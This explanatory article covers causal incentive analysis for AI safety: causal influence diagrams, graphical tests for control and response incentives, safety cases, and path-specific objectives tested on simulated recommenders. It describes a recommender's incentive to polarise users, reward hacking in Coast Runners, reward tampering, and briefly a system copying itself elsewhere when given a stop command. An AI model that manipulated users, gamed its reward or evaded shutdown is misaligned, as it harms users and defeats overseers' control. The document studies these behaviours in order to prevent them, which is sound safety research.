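# Causal incentive analysis and its use in AI safety arguments

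## What are causal influence diagrams, and what does a safety argument need?

Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of causes and effects to work out what an AI system would gain by knowing or influencing. In this graph, called a causal influence diagram, arrows stand for causes, some nodes stand for the system's decisions, and others stand for the quantity that its designers train it to maximise. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, among others, have developed the method since 2019. They combined two older tools, the influence diagrams of decision analysis and the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They hoped to find out, before anyone trains or deploys a system, which set-ups reward it for manipulating users, tampering with its own reward or resisting shutdown.

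### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

An arrow in a causal graph means that changing one variable from outside would change another, with everything else held fixed. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. Turning on the sprinkler today makes the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. Following the arrows in a causal graph never leads back to the starting point.

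We can then add probabilities to the graph. Suppose that the sprinkler runs on 30% of days, that the grass is always green afterwards, and that without the sprinkler it is green 30% of the time. Seeing green grass should then raise our estimate that the sprinkler ran from 30% to about 59%. By contrast, an intervention sets a variable, or replaces its function, from outside and leaves the other functions as they are. If someone lays green turf, the chance that the sprinkler ran stays at 30%. We need the direction of the arrow to work this out. A table of how often the two things occur together is not enough, because a graph with the arrow reversed would fit the same table.

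A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Answering it requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed by a function from its direct causes and random noise. Because all the randomness is in the noise, an analyst can hold the background circumstances of the case fixed and change one thing. For example, suppose that it rains on 30% of days, that the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and that the grass is green only if it gets water from one or the other. The sprinkler was on and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? Since the sprinkler was on, the chance that it was raining drops from 30% to zero. The analyst then switches the sprinkler off in the model, overriding its usual rule, and keeps the weather dry. The grass gets no water, so it would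 not have been green.

Counterfactuals go beyond what experiments can check. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with pairs of models much like the following. Suppose trials find that 90% of watered lawns thrive and 10% of dry ones do. In one model, nine lawns in ten thrive only when watered and the tenth thrives only when dry. In another, eight in ten need water, one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. Both models predict the same trial results, but they differ about a lawn that thrived dry. In the first, watering would have killed it, while in the second it would have thrived anyway. This matters because the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive, one of the method's central concepts, compares hypothetical worlds in this way. The usual test for such an incentive needs only the diagram's arrows, which is a large part of its appeal.

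### Adding an agent

Hammond and colleagues next add a decision to the example by giving control of the sprinkler to Mr Jones, who likes green grass. The sprinkler becomes a decision node and the greenness of the grass a utility node, while rain remains a chance node. The arrow from rain to sprinkler now means that Mr Jones sees the weather before he decides. His policy is the rule he uses to choose a decision based on what he observes. He does best by turning the sprinkler on in dry weather, and in the rain either choice works equally well.

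*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram, in its general form, as a causal graph whose nodes are divided into decisions, utilities and the rest. Each variable except the decision has a function that determines it from its causes. The agent's policy supplies the missing function, which gives an ordinary structural causal model that supports interventions and counterfactuals as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total of the utility nodes. The diagram itself contains no numbers, so it represents every model with those arrows, and a conclusion drawn from the diagram alone has to hold for all of them.

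Reinforcement learning fits this form naturally. A system acts in an environment and receives reward, a numerical score for how things went, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw the smallest case in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The system sees the current state and picks an action, the state and action determine the next state, and the next state determines the reward. The action is the decision node and the reward is the utility node. Problems arise when the reward measures something slightly different from what the designers intended. Carey cites the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which a system trained on the game's score learned to collect the same power-ups repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

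The running example, also from *Agent Incentives*, is a content recommender. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its designers train it to maximise clicks. The decision (which posts to show) affects the utility (clicks) by two routes. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the algorithm to use the direct route and leave the user's opinions alone, but the objective counts clicks from both routes equally. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this could go wrong because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feeling could lead to more clicks.

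"Opinion" is a vaguer variable than "sprinkler". According to a reply in the discussion below Hammond and colleagues' post, causal claims become objective once there are definite ways to measure and set each variable. A sprinkler can be set with a switch, but the analyst has to decide what would count as measuring or changing a user's opinion before the arrows into and out of it have an exact meaning.

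### From advice to prediction

Influence diagrams began as an aid for making hard decisions. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, they were first used in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that measured the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A conventional decision tree, with a branch for every scenario, would have been too large. The new diagrams needed fewer probability estimates and also helped analysts, experts and policymakers talk to one another. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard had already defined the value of getting information before a decision.

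The diagrams caught on less well among computer scientists. In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), Pearl attributed this to the lack of a formal basis for features such as independence between variables and efficient inference, which his own Bayesian networks had from the start. Pearl's later work gave networks of this kind an explicit causal meaning. Carey explains that ordinary influence diagrams guarantee a causal reading only for the effects of the decision, not for the other arrows. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid with a function behind each variable, and later work on AI incentives builds on it.

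That work changed whose decision the diagram describes. Decision analysts drew diagrams to tell clients what to do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues write that "we invert the perspective". The decision now belongs to a machine learning system, and the person reading the diagram, typically the designer, wants to know what the system will do. The mathematics hardly changes, but the argument needs a further assumption. Advice to take the optimal action is good even if the client ignores it, whereas a prediction that a system will act optimally is only as good as the assumption that training brings it close to the optimum.

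In the first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (February 2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked which parts of its surroundings an agent would benefit from observing and which from controlling. One of their examples was a system that recommends calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot observe how active the user is, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. Observing the true activity level would help it, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count would add nothing. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (June 2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the leading proposals for building safe advanced AI in the same notation, so that readers could compare the proposals' objectives and causal assumptions.

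Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that the early definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. For example, the recommender could get more clicks if it could choose what users believed before they ever opened the app, but the posts it shows can't change those earlier beliefs. The resulting revision introduced the instrumental control incentive, which requires that an agent both benefit from controlling something and be able to control it.

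Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tom Everitt, then at DeepMind, founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to an announcement by the institute. The group's paper list runs from early studies to work on fairness, deception, shutdown, games between several agents, and methods for discovering whether a system contains an agent. In an introduction to the programme for a wider audience, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hoped that it might give regulators a better idea of "what should count as sufficient evidence of safety".

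### Safety cases and their premises

Engineers in other industries have a standard way to present such evidence, called a safety case. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each premise. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in those sectors had assured safety by following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on whether this made them examine the safety of the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars with machine-learning components, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the later uses.

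Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, argument and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reader otherwise.

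For an AI system of modest abilities, the safety argument can be simply that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues see two other possible arguments: that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system will not use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. Incentive analysis bears mainly on the second of these, which is harder to show. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who argue that safety cases can create false assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write or review, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

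### No incentive, no goal, no harm

Suppose the recommender's designers change its objective and announce that it will not manipulate anyone. They could mean that the new objective gives no incentive to shift users' opinions, that the trained model does not have shifting opinions as a goal, or that the system, in use, does not harm users by shifting their opinions. None of these claims follows from another without further premises.

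Whether there is an incentive depends on the objective and the environment, not on the trained network. An incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain, and its presence or absence can be proved from a given diagram. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) similarly distinguishes auditing a fixed model from auditing a training procedure. Auditing a fixed model for fairness involves choosing a measure of fairness and computing it for that model, while auditing a training procedure involves asking whether every optimal predictor for its objective would be unfair.

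Whether the model has the goal depends on what training produced. Training selects for behaviour that scores well in the situations it covers, and more than one goal can lead to such behaviour. The same tutorial gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin's position did not vary in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent failed to go after it. The reward was correct, but the training data never separated "get the coin" from "go to where the coin usually is". Likewise, a recommender could learn a tendency to manipulate opinions even if an optimal policy for its objective would have no use for it.

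Harm depends on what happens to users, so a system can cause it without having an incentive or a goal to do so. A recommender could polarise its users as a side effect of showing them what they like, without gaining any clicks from the polarisation. *Agent Incentives* deliberately excludes such side effects from the instrumental control incentive, and Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive, which covers both instrumental influence and side effects. Conversely, a system with a strong incentive to manipulate may do no damage because it is too weak to succeed or because a safeguard stops it.

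A proof that there is no incentive also assumes that the diagram is right. Everitt and colleagues accept that the causal relationships must be known, but reply that many of them follow directly from design choices. This holds for the arrows a designer controls, such as what the recommender observes and what its score depends on. It helps much less with how posts change minds, which nobody designed. The arrows also don't show how large an effect is. The arrow from posts to opinion is the same whether a year of scrolling changes a user's politics slightly or completely.

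## How does a diagram reveal an incentive?

The arrows in a diagram are often enough to show that an incentive cannot exist, even though they carry no numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for a diagram with one decision and prove a graphical criterion for each, which is a test that uses only the arrows. Value of information concerns what an agent would gain by knowing, and the response incentive concerns what it would react to. Value of control and the instrumental control incentive both concern what it would gain by changing. To test for a response incentive or value of control, the analyst must first work out which observations are useless to the agent. To test for value of information, the analyst applies the same check to the variable in question.

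### Which observations carry information

Influence runs only forwards along arrows, but information can also run backwards, as it did from the green grass to the sprinkler. To check whether one variable carries information about another, the analyst therefore looks at paths that follow arrows in either direction. The standard rule for whether information can pass along these paths, given what the agent already observes, is called d-separation.

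Whether observing a variable blocks or opens a path depends on how the arrows meet at that variable. In the fitness-tracker example of Everitt and colleagues, a chain runs from physical activity through the step count to the estimate of walking distance, so the estimate gives information about activity only to someone who hasn't seen the step count. Observation also blocks the path at a fork, where two variables share a cause. Activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness until someone observes activity directly. Observation has the opposite effect where two arrows point into the same variable. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake are independent, but either can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Observing the alarm opens the path, and so does observing one of its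 effects, such as a call from the security company.

A path is open if information can pass through every variable on it. If no open path joins two variables, the observed variables d-separate them, and the two are independent given those observations in every model with that graph. If an open path remains, the two are dependent given those observations in at least one such model.

An observation is useless, or "nonrequisite", if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived before deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. Information passes from the forecast back to tomorrow's weather and on to the grass, because he doesn't observe that weather. The newspaper's arrival is connected to the grass only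 through his decision, so it is nonrequisite.

Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. The agent can do just as well without these arrows. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues take any optimal policy and alter it so that it treats each nonrequisite observation as if it always had the same value. The altered policy is still optimal because, given the remaining observations, the nonrequisite ones provide no information about the utility.

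### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding:

V(X observed) > V(X hidden)

Here V is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves. In one of Carey's examples, a player earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. Seeing the coin first guarantees the point, while guessing blind earns half a point on average, so the value of information is 0.5.

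The test is to draw an arrow from X to the decision and check whether X would then be a requisite observation, so it can be used even if the agent doesn't actually see X. The test doesn't apply to effects of the decision, since the new arrow would create a loop.

Researchers had known since the 1990s that an observation that fails this test has no value to the agent. Proving that every variable that passes could have value was harder. An open path means that X and the utility can be correlated, but a correlation need not change the best choice. Everitt and colleagues prove the result by building a model for any diagram that passes. They place hidden variables along the open path, each randomly +1 or −1, and reward the agent for matching the last one. X supplies the first sign, and the agent's other observations show only whether neighbouring signs agree. The agent can combine these observations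 with X to work out the last sign, but without X it can do no better than chance.

### Response incentives and the grade predictor

An agent may want information that it has no way of getting. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would help, but the pilot's decisions can't respond to it. A response incentive requires such a response. X has one if, for every optimal policy, there is some value x and some setting ε of the background noise such that

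D(x, ε) ≠ D(ε)

D(ε) is the decision that the policy makes in circumstances ε, and D(x, ε) is its decision in the same circumstances after someone sets X to x. The policy stays fixed, so the agent cannot learn a new rule after the change.

The criterion is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. Without such a path, X can affect the decision only through useless observations, if at all, so an optimal policy that ignores those observations makes the same decision whatever happens to X.

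Designers want some response incentives and not others. A system should respond to its off switch, but a university may not want its admissions software to respond to race. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second case with a model that predicts applicants' university grades. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school applicants attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are the applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

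Gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction removes its arrow to the predicted grade. The arrow from high school stays, which leaves a path from race through high school to the predicted grade. The diagram therefore permits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never sees race. It permits no value of information for race, because high school accounts for everything that race could reveal about the grade. A designer who asked only whether knowing an applicant's race would help the predictor would miss the problem.

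The result connects to a definition called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute from a to a′ would not change the chance of any decision d, given the observations o:

Pr(D(a′) = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. The earlier graphical test checked only whether the attribute was a direct or indirect cause of the decision. That test flags both race and gender, since a badly chosen predictor could discriminate on either. The response criterion flags only race, because discriminating by race can make the predictions more accurate.

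Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor, which removes the path from race. The diagram also shows that this takes away the predictor's only useful input. With gender alone, it can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone. Race also now has value of information, so if some other input turned out to correlate with race, the predictor would have an incentive to use it.

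If there is no response incentive on an attribute, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but other optimal policies may not, so a predictor can still be unfair. For example, if two predictions were equally accurate for some applicants, a predictor could use gender to choose between them and still be optimal.

### Value of control and the control incentive

Value of control asks whether the agent would do better if it could also choose how a variable behaves. For a variable X, the condition is

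max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U(g)]

where π is the agent's policy, g is a new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one, and U(g) is the utility once g is in place. A player who could set the coin instead of guessing it would again gain half a point. The criterion is a directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction. Mr Jones would value control of the weather, and also of the forecast, which he would like to be more accurate. The newspaper's only route to the grass runs through an observation he can ignore, so controlling it is worth nothing to him.

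The instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, counts only variables that the agent's decision can affect. Everitt and colleagues explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it by every other route. Leave the second copy as the optimal policy has it, and change the first to some alternative d. There is a control incentive on X if this changes the expected utility, for every optimal policy:

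E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

X(d) is the value X would have taken under decision d. U(X(d)) is the utility when X has that value and the actual decision is otherwise unchanged, and o is what the agent observes.

As an example with invented numbers, let D = 1 mean that the content recommender shows polarising posts and D = 0 that it shows neutral ones. The user's opinion O follows the posts, so O = D. The probability of a click is 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D. Polarising posts are less appealing in themselves, which lowers the probability by 0.1, but polarised users click more, which raises it by 0.3.

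| Click probability | Moderate user (O = 0) | Polarised user (O = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts (D = 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Polarising posts (D = 1) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Because the posts determine the user's opinion, the recommender can reach only two of these cells, 0.5 and 0.7, and its optimal choice is to polarise. The test for a control incentive is to keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. The click probability drops from 0.7 to 0.4, so there is a control incentive on opinion. Opinion also has value of control, because a recommender that could set opinions directly would show neutral posts to a polarised user and achieve a click probability of 0.8.

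Now suppose that polarisation adds only 0.05 to the click probability instead of 0.3. Polarising posts then yield 0.45 and neutral ones 0.5, so the optimal recommender doesn't change users' opinions. There is still a control incentive under the definition, because neutral posts shown to a polarised user would yield 0.55. A control incentive therefore implies that the system's influence over the variable matters to its score, but an optimal system may still leave the variable unchanged.

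Carey compares this with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to choose as it did were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the first version of the example, the recommender would switch to neutral posts if users were sure to be polarised, so it polarises them intentionally. In the second version, it has no intent to influence opinion. Both versions have the same diagram, and Carey proves that the two concepts share a graphical criterion, so the arrows cannot distinguish the two versions.

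That criterion is a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. A missing path rules out a control incentive because either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to a utility. In the first case, changing the first copy of the decision leaves X as it was. In the second, X may change but the utility doesn't. Either way, U(X(d)) equals U in every possible circumstance, so the two expectations are equal.

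If the path is missing, no policy, optimal or not, gets any of its utility by influencing X, though the system could still change X as a side effect. A missing response path gives only the weaker assurance that some optimal policy ignores the variable.

In the recommender's diagram, the criterion permits a control incentive on the opinions that the posts influence, but not on the opinions users held beforehand. It also permits one on clicks, as it does on any utility that a decision can affect. Designers want the recommender to control clicks, so they have to judge for themselves which of the permitted incentives are harmful.

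### What a missing path proves

Carey explains that the proofs show all four criteria to be sound and complete when there is a single decision. A criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with the same diagram. It is complete if it rules out an incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so.

A safety argument relies on the criterion's soundness. If the designers can show that no path runs from the recommender's decision through opinion to its utility, they have ruled out the control incentive without measuring anything about users. Finding a path shows only that the incentive is compatible with the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness for the control criterion by constructing one model in which the incentive appears. Each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is set to zero, so the utility equals the decision.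 No real recommender works like this, and Carey acknowledges that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the path is. He suggests it might be possible to prove that the incentive is almost always present in such cases, because a similar result holds for open paths and statistical dependence.

If the criterion can't rule out an incentive, no other test of the same diagram can, because the criterion is complete. The designers then need either numbers or a different design, such as an objective that excludes clicks gained by changing opinions.

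This method works only if the arrows show the real causes, including those between variables that the agent doesn't control. In the numerical example, opinion always equals the posts, so 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D equals 0.5 + 0.2·D. A second diagram could therefore show clicks depending on the posts alone. Both models predict a click rate of 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.7 for polarising ones, so an experiment that varied only the posts could never tell them apart, yet only the first has a control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why ordinary influence diagrams are not enough for this purpose. To find out which model is right, the company would have to change opinions by some means other than the posts and see whether clicks changed.

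### Strength, and where to draw the agent

The arrows in a diagram don't show the size of an effect, so Everitt and colleagues accept that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives. Measuring strength is hard even with good data, because U(X(d)) combines a world where the user saw polarising posts with one where the same user's opinions developed as if they had not. Carey points out that experiments can't in general determine such quantities without further assumptions.

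The same limitation applies to incentives that designers want. The response criterion can show that a system may have reason to react to a stop command, but not that it will react by stopping. A system that copied itself to another computer when it received the command would also count as responding.

A diagram also has the same arrows in all circumstances. Everitt and colleagues write that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in such diagrams, and Carey suggests that a tree of possible events would describe some situations better.

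Another difficulty is deciding what to count as the agent and its utility. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the system estimates how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole algorithm as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the environment to the reward, so the criterion permits a control incentive on the next state. If the diagram instead shows only the last step, the utility is the estimate itself. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on any path to the utility and there is no control incentive on it.

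Both drawings show the same program with the same effects on the environment. In the second drawing, the program's influence on the next state counts as a side effect, even though training may have tuned that influence closely to the reward. Anyone who argues from a missing path therefore has to justify the choice of utility node as well as the arrows.

### Several decisions

A reinforcement learning system usually makes many decisions in a row. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision tests to it. The analyst can treat the choice of the entire policy as one decision, but then can't say at which step an incentive arises. Or the analyst can examine one decision at a time and treat the others as part of the environment, although those other decisions may adapt to the change under study. *MONA* (2025), a proposal to train systems on immediate reward plus an overseer's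 forecast, uses the second method and applies the control criterion to each action separately.

Carey's thesis shows that a missing path still rules out an incentive when an agent makes several decisions. He considers a lock with two dials that opens only at 9 and 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has a control incentive on the second, but one that has set the first to 8 does not, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next. An incentive at one decision can thus depend on the rules the agent follows at the others. Carey distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it must hold for all or only some of those rules, and whether the rules must be optimal. The weakest version requires only that some set of rules for the other decisions, optimal or not, produces the incentive. For that version, the other decisions can be treated as chance variables with unknown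 functions, so the single-decision criterion applies. If the diagram lacks the path that criterion requires, the weakest version is ruled out and therefore so are the other three, for both response and control incentives.

Completeness has been harder to extend to diagrams with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete criterion for value of information in this setting. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which the agent can always choose the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This condition holds for any agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. The test deletes useless observation links one at a time and checks again after each deletion, because removing one link can make another useless. Earlier work had shown that the deleted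 links have no value, and this paper proved that every remaining link from a chance variable has value in some model.

The old proof, which rewards a decision for matching X, doesn't work here because a later decision may be able to match X instead. The new proof gives the later decision a task that reveals what the earlier one did. In the simplest case, the model draws a string of random bits, and the first decision determines which bit the second one sees. The second earns a point by naming a position in the string and the bit at that position. It can be certain only of the bit it saw, so its answer reveals the first decision, and the utility can then reward the first decision for matching X. For longer sequences of decisions, the proof nests such tasks in a tree.

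van Merwijk and colleagues apply the result to a robot that receives suggestions from a human, and confirm that observing the suggestions can be valuable to it. They have also added the test to PyCID, an open-source software library for causal influence diagrams. It doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision, where the old criterion is known to be too permissive. An agent may have no need to look up its earlier choice, since it can simply plan always to make the same one. Response and control incentives were left for future work. For diagrams that are not soluble, such as those in which neither of two decisions can see what the other was, Carey proves that information can have value in many cases where existing tests failed to settle the matter, but a complete criterion is still missing.

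Everitt and colleagues point out that extra information can lower an agent's best achievable utility when the agent faces an adversary. An opponent who knows that the agent is better informed may play more cautiously, and the agent may end up worse off. This can't happen in a single-agent problem, because the agent can ignore the extra information.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models themselves by adding limits on which decisions are allowed and inputs whose values the model leaves open. Analysts can then build a long problem by joining smaller models at the variables they share, and can represent a continuing process with a repeating model that discounts future utility. If the later decisions and their observations d-separate the shared variables from the later utilities, the analyst can solve the parts separately,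 starting with the later stage and working backwards.

Benthall and Lujan illustrate this with a consumer who divides spending between two periods. Normally, the consumer's second-period decision depends on the first period only through the amount saved. If past spending also raises the standard of living the consumer is used to, the decision depends on that standard too. Their framework deals with a single agent and provides ways to build and solve such models, but no new tests for incentives.

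## Can training remove an incentive that the environment creates?

The posts a recommender shows can change users' opinions, which in turn affect its score. Designers can't remove these causal links from the world, but they can change which effects the score counts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system only on the effects of its actions that travel along chosen causal paths. Under a path-specific objective, a recommender gets credit for clicks that come from showing people interesting posts, but not for clicks that come from changing their opinions.

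### Delicate states

The more obvious remedy is a better reward that penalizes manipulation. To write one, the designers would have to specify which opinions a user ought to hold, or which changes of opinion count as harm. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why it may be hard to write a reward for some part of the environment. People may disagree about which states of that part are better, as with political views, or they may agree but be unable to describe their ranking precisely. The law may forbid the reward, since a trading system that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation. The reward may also be unenforceable if the part in question is the code that calculates it, because a system that alters the code can also remove the penalty for doing so.

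"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Leaving that part out of the reward doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence it if it affects something the reward does count. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks can still have an incentive to change users' opinions, because their opinions affect what they click on.

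Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people manage to think for themselves even though many influences pull them in different directions.

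### Cutting the paths

In this method, the designers first divide the state of the environment at each time step into a robust part S, which the system may freely influence, and a delicate part Z. For the recommender, Z is the user's opinions, and S might include how often the user visits. The designers then cut the arrows in the causal diagram that run into Z from the system's action and from S, at the present step and all later ones. They have to cut the arrows from S because the action could otherwise affect opinions indirectly, for example by making the user visit more often and so read more.

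The delicate state now lacks some of its inputs, and something has to replace them. Farquhar and colleagues use a definition that Pearl published in 2001, the path-specific effect, which compares an action a with a default action ā. Along the chosen paths, each variable receives the values that its causes take under a. Along the cut arrows, it receives the values that its causes would have had under ā. The effect of a on an outcome Y is then

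Y(a along the chosen paths, ā along the cut arrows) − Y(ā)

To turn this into a training objective for a system that acts repeatedly, they evaluate one action at a time and assume that later actions follow the policy the system currently expects to use. Their Proposition 1 states that the path-specific objective for action a equals, up to a constant,

U(a, Z(ā))

Here Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action, while everything else responds to a as usual. The constant is the expected utility of the default action, which is the same for every a and so doesn't affect which action is best.

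The proof that the control incentive is gone applies the graphical criterion to the cut diagram, because a policy that is optimal for the new objective would maximise ordinary reward in that diagram. The cut diagram has no path from the action to the delicate state, and therefore no path from the action through that state to the utility.

In the numerical example, the probability of a click was 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D, where D = 1 meant polarising posts and O = 1 a polarised user. Under the ordinary objective, polarising posts score 0.7 and neutral posts 0.5. Now suppose the objective holds opinion at its value under a default of neutral posts, which leave the user moderate (O = 0). Neutral posts then score 0.5 and polarising posts 0.4, so the optimal recommender shows neutral posts. The company's real click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5, because the extra clicks depended on making users polarised.

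The recommender can still observe the user's current opinions and choose posts to suit them. If those opinions change for some unrelated reason, its choice of posts can change too.

### Choosing the default

In this example the choice of default doesn't affect the decision. If the designers held opinion at O = 1 instead, neutral posts would score 0.8 and polarising ones 0.7. In other problems the best action depends on the delicate state, so a badly chosen default could lead to a bad policy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the missing values.

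| Default | How the designers fill in the delicate state | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how it would develop if a trusted policy chose the actions | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how it usually changes from one step to the next | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Fixed state | Keep it at its present value | A way to record it, and little expected change |

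They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In every case, the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns. Filling in the value the delicate state would actually take under the system's own policy gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same idea. Everitt and colleagues suggested learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender according to the frozen model, which amounts to a fixed state. Current-reward optimisation, which judges future outcomes by today's reward function, does the same for a system that could tamper with its reward. Other researchers proposed rewards based on what would have happened if the system had not acted, which use a policy baseline. Decoupled approval, in which the overseer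 gives feedback on a different action from the one the system takes, also uses a policy baseline. In 2016, Jessica Taylor described the general idea, mostly for single decisions, as maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these proposals need the delicate state to be stable, an assumption the earlier work had not acknowledged.

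### Testing the objective

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment is a small task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get past only by pushing the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person in and earns 10. The researchers also calculated a corrected score that deducts 11 for pushing, which gives this agent −1. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, so it takes the long route and earns 1 with or without the deduction.

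Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it occasionally pushed the person by accident. When the person was already in the river, the agent took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected score. They count this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent that always took the long way would have scored lower after an accident. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

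The second experiment uses a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. Small neural networks recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Each network learns from its clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have become loyal and predictable. The experiment treats preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and calculates the selection score as if preferences had followed a default course. In one version of this default, preferences stay as they began. In another, they develop as they would under random recommendations, and in a third, each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

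Across 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

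None of the methods stopped the simulated users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users came to like anything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly showed each user the same topics. These dynamics were assumptions of the simulation, so the size of the improvement can't be used to predict what would happen on a real platform. The experiment does confirm that preferences can drift a long way even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

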